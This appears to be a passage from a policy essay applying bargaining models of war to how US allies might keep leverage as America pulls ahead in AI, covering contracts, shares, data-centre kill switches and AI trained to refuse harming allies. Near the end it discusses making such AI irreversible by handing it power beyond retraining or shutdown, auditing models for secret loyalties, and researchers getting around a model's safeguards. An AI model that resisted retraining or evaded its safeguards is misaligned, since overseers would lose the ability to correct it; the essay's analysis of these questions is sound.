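δ × M(leader, next period) − M(leader, now) > B − [M(leader, now) + M(ally, now)].

In the example, the shift on the left is 0.9 × 7.2 − 5.6 = 0.88, and the surplus on the right is 10 − 8 = 2. The shift is too small to rule out a deal. Even if p fell to zero, the leader could credibly promise 2.8.

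However, the figure of 3.52 holds only if the ally keeps all the surplus from later agreements. In Fearon's 1995 model, the rising side sets the later terms and leaves the other side only what it could get by fighting. The ally would then receive 0.8 from next year on, and the leader's best offer would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72. That is less than 2.4, so the ally acts now unless it receives at least 0.68 more in a form the leader can't take back.

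The leader would gladly concede this much, because it would keep 7.6 if the ally settled for 2.4, compared with 5.6 after a conflict. They fail to agree because of a commitment problem, in which a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself today to keep its promises. This problem can arise even if the ally doesn't expect an attack. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. For an ally, that peace could mean paying whatever American developers charge for an outdated model.

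Fearon notes that the declining side has a commitment problem too. If the ally could commit to resisting next year instead of accepting worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would not need to act now. But by next year, resisting would leave it worse off than giving in, and the leader knows that.

US allies are probably closer to 1.72 than to 3.52, because the EU could not get even an informal guarantee of future access when it joined Pax Silica.

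### Slow declines and fast ones

The leader can pay at most one unit in any year, so how fast the ally declines matters as well as how far. The table assumes the leader dictates the terms every year and pays just enough to keep the ally from acting.

| How p falls from 0.30 to 0.10 | Payment needed in the first year | Can the leader make it? |
|---|---|---|
| By 0.20 in one year | 1.68 | No |
| By 0.10 a year for two years | 0.96 | Yes |
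| By 0.02 a year for ten years | 0.38 | Yes |

In the slowest case, the payment starts at 0.38, shrinks to 0.24 by the tenth year, then drops to 0.08 and stays there. The early payments are higher than the 0.24 a year that acting would bring because the leader has to compensate the ally for the bargaining power it is about to lose. An ally that receives generous terms during its decline could easily mistake them for a sign of how the leader will treat it afterwards.

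If the same decline is spread over two years instead of one, a deal becomes possible. An ally therefore has reason to ask the leader to slow down as well as to share. Forethought proposes that middle powers demand a pause or slowdown if they see the United States heading for total dominance, though it thinks Washington might refuse. A slowdown would also be easy to reverse.

How slowly p must fall depends on how much the two sides care about the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall of only 0.01 a period would be too fast for an ally that starts at 0.30, because the leader would have to give it 1.03 in the first period. Krainin (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about preventive wars, which states fight to keep a rival from growing stronger. A slow but persistent shift in power can cause such a war, sometimes only after a delay.

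### What acting would secure

In Powell's game, fighting settles the division for good because it eliminates one side. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object in *The Armed Peace* (2006) that real wars rarely end this way. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without a total military victory. If both sides survive, the rising one can still break its promises, so it isn't clear what the declining one gained by fighting. They conclude that a large, rapid shift in power is necessary for this kind of war but not sufficient.

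The objection is even stronger for an ally, which could never eliminate the United States. The ally's lock-in value of 2.4 assumes that acting secures 0.24 a year forever. If it instead secures 0.24 a year for a limited time, and the ally then gets the 0.08 a year that its weaker position would bring anyway, acting is better than the leader's best offer of 1.72 only if the gain lasts at least nine years. An export stop ends when exports resume, so the ally would have to use it to win something that lasts.

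The leader can also end a threat sooner by making it harmless. Suppose an ally gets a concession worth 0.09 a year because it controls some input. If the leader needs ten years to replace the input, the concession is worth 0.59 in total. If the leader needs only three years, as it might for memory or chemicals, the concession is worth 0.24. In the second case, replacing the input saves the leader 0.66, so it would spend up to that much to stop depending on the ally.

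Powell describes a similar calculation by states deciding whether to go to war, which compare the cost of deterring an enemy forever with the cost of trying to get rid of it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that paying to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Replacing a supplier is much less drastic than going to war, and the American investment in MP Materials suggests that Washington is willing to do it.

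### Losing a position slice by slice

In these examples, the ally loses power for reasons it can't control. But allies also help to cause their own decline, because the machines and chips they supply help the US advance. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies this kind of problem in a model where two states divide a territory, and each state's current share determines its chance of winning a future war. In every period, one state announces a new division, and the other either accepts it or fights.

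Fearon shows that the second state never fights, as long as small changes in territory cause only small changes in power. It gives in to the first demand, even though this makes the next one harder to refuse, because the first state always takes a slice just thin enough that fighting over it isn't worthwhile. Schelling called this "salami tactics".

In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and each slice is

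c × (1 − δ)²,

where c is the cost of fighting to the state that is losing territory. Suppose an ally holds 0.30, the discount factor is 0.9 and a conflict would cost the ally one full unit. The leader takes 0.01 a year. The ally is down to 0.20 after ten years and 0.10 after 20, and eventually has nothing. If the conflict would cost it twice as much, it loses 0.02 a year.

If territory did not affect power, the leader would take 0.10 in the first year and then stop. When territory does affect power, the ally knows that each loss will weaken it, so it resists more and gives up only a tenth as much at first. But it keeps losing territory long after its total losses have passed 0.10.

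The losses stop if power depends less on territory. Suppose each change in territory affects the odds of winning only half as much, so that an ally holding 0.30 of the territory has a 40% chance of winning. With the same costs as before, the leader could take nothing more from it. If power is instead very sensitive to territory, the successive losses grow, and the smaller side loses everything or nearly everything.

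A sudden jump in power can cause bargaining to break down. In one of Fearon's examples, crossing a river would immediately make one state far stronger. The other state may prefer to fight before the crossing, because it could not believe a promise to advance no further. This leads to war only if the state making the demands would rather fight than keep what it has.

Powell calculates how large the jump must be when both sides care greatly about the future. If the declining side makes the offers, the jump must be at least d / (1 − d), or 0.25 when d is 0.20. If the rising side makes the offers, any jump can be enough, because the declining side gets none of the surplus to offset its loss.

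Finland faced such a choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. Fearon writes that Stalin seems to have wanted the islands for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use them to demand more, and the two countries fought a war in which both suffered heavy losses.

An ally that supplies chipmaking machines is especially tempted to let the leader pull ahead in small steps, because it gets paid for each one. No single EUV machine determines who leads in AI, so it would never be worth it for the Dutch government to start a crisis over one. Over several years, though, the machines help American companies build the data centres and models that widen their lead.

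It is less clear that each delivery weakens the Dutch bargaining position. Land stays useful indefinitely, but existing chips soon make up a small share of the total, which grows 2.5-fold a year. American companies therefore need new machines every year to keep growing, and may need them more as demand for compute rises. As long as that continues, the Netherlands is like the ally whose losses stop.

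An ally could lose its leverage suddenly if AI helped American companies do without the ally's supplier, for example by designing another way to print advanced chips. ASML spent more than 20 years developing EUV, and much of that time went into building and testing hardware, which AI can probably speed up less than design work. Still, an ally that expected such a breakthrough would have a strong reason to use its leverage before it happened.

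Fearon's states know exactly where the river is, but an ally may not know when it has reached the equivalent point, because developers can use a new AI model internally for months before announcing it. The ally could therefore keep delivering machines after it would have wanted to stop.

### Which concessions would survive

Fearon's 1995 article suggests that the rising side could remedy this by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Under the European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, so they had less reason to attack it. In the first example, the ally would be willing to wait if a transfer of chips or technology kept its p at about 0.19 next year instead of 0.10. It would not need a promise, because if the leader tried to take away its share, the ally could get that share by acting.

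The value of a promised payment depends on how confident the ally is that the leader will keep making it. An annual payment that starts next year and is certain to continue would have to be about 0.076 to be worth 0.68 today. If the ally sees a 10% chance each year that the leader will cancel for good, the payment has to be 0.16. In practice, the risk would probably grow over time, because the leader would have less to fear from the ally each year.

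| Concession | Who could undo it, and how | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of access | The US government by an order, or the developer by withholding a model | Lost sales and trust |
| Contract with a developer | The developer by breaking it or not renewing it, or the government by banning the export | Possible damages for a breach, but probably none after a ban |
| Data centre on allied soil | The developer by switching off its model, or the government by stopping new chips | Loss of the site if the ally seizes it |
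| Shares in AI companies | The US government by freezing, taxing or seizing them | Alarm among other foreign investors |
| AI designed to refuse to harm allies | The government or developer by retraining or replacing it | Small now, but very large if such AI already held real power |

**Promises of access.** The June order took effect immediately, and one president's promise would not stop the next from issuing a similar order. An act of Congress would be harder to reverse. But any promise also has to cover models that do not exist yet, and the leader could keep to its wording while delivering a weaker version or a late one.

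**Contracts.** A contract is stronger than a statement of intent because a developer that breaks it can be taken to court. But contracts usually excuse a company from doing what the law forbids, so an export ban could end the service without making anyone liable. An ally can limit its losses by paying monthly rather than in advance. A large contract also gives the developer a reason to lobby Washington on the ally's behalf, as long as the ally remains an important customer.

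An ally that hosted American data centres would have valuable assets on its territory that its police could seize, and Forethought thinks the companies would also gain a stronger position against their own government. If the ally seized a site, it could use the chips to run open-weight models, but it might not get the American model, since the developer could erase it or keep it encrypted.

The site would also lose importance quickly. If it held 10% of a developer's compute and received no new chips while the developer's total grew 2.5-fold a year, its share would fall to 0.64% after three years. The leader could make the site almost worthless as leverage for the ally just by building elsewhere.

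**Shares.** Forethought suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies once those companies go public, again in return for guarantees of access. The guarantee would be another contract, but the shares would have value apart from it. They suit a declining ally because they should gain value when American companies pull further ahead.

Shares in American AI companies count as a concession only if an ally gets them at a discount or from a portion reserved for allies. An ally that simply buys them at the market price has paid for them in full. Washington could later freeze the shares, as it and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, but doing that to a friendly country would frighten other foreigners who own American shares. Raising the tax on dividends would cause less alarm. Shares also provide money rather than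 access to AI, so they are little help if Washington won't allow the sale of the model an ally needs.

**Kill switches.** Forethought's more drastic idea, meant for a time when everyone understands what is at stake, is to give allies kill switches that could destroy data centres in the United States if Washington withdrew access. This would preserve some of the allies' bargaining power even if the United States no longer needed their chips. But using a kill switch would mean attacking a nuclear-armed protector, so the threat would be credible only if an ally feared for its survival. The United States could also build data centres without kill switches, and allies might not find out.

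### AI that refuses to harm allies

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls it a "Vassal's Wager" when a middle power sides with a superpower and hopes it wins the race to superintelligence. If a middle power backs the United States against China, for example, the wager succeeds only if the United States wins, keeps control of its AI, and then treats its ally well when the ally can do little in return.

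The second stage of Forethought's plan addresses this danger. Middle powers would demand that American superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. It could still make the United States much richer than everyone else, though citizens of other countries might also be very rich by today's standards.

Such an AI would guarantee an ally's independence but not its access to the technology. Forethought mentions a variant in which the AI would also be trained to ensure that middle powers keep equal access to frontier systems. Allies would value that more, but Washington would presumably be less willing to agree to it.

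In Forethought's optimistic case, the United States would give up little by refusing to crush other nations, because it doesn't particularly want to seize control of them. In return, they would cooperate with it economically and would not attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that America's adversaries might take extreme preventive action if they came to see American AI as a severe enough threat, so it could be in the United States' interest to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, also thinks that commitment problems add to the risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence. Allies may therefore benefit from restraints that Washington adopts mainly to reassure China, which could threaten the United States with much more than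 an ally could on its own.

The refusal is hard to make permanent. The US government could retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one, pass new laws or send the army to destroy the data centres. Forethought concludes that to rule out all of this, the United States would have to hand over military and political power to AI permanently, which Americans might well regard as insane. If Washington can reverse the refusal, it is only another promise. But making it irreversible could be dangerous for everyone if the AI turned out to have other faults.

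Current safeguards offer allies little reassurance. In June, Amazon's researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards with only a customer's access, and a government or developer that controlled the model could do much more. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. An audit might reveal that a model secretly served one group, but allies would also need to know that nobody could retrain or replace the model afterwards. Forethought compares checking this to predicting who would win a civil war.

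Forethought therefore expects any such handover to be gradual, with no clear moment when people lost the ability to take back control. It advises middle powers to start asking early, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. They could begin by asking to see the rules governing how powerful AI used by the US government behaves, and pressing for military AI that obeys international law. Washington could reverse either step, but only by changing rules that its allies had already seen.
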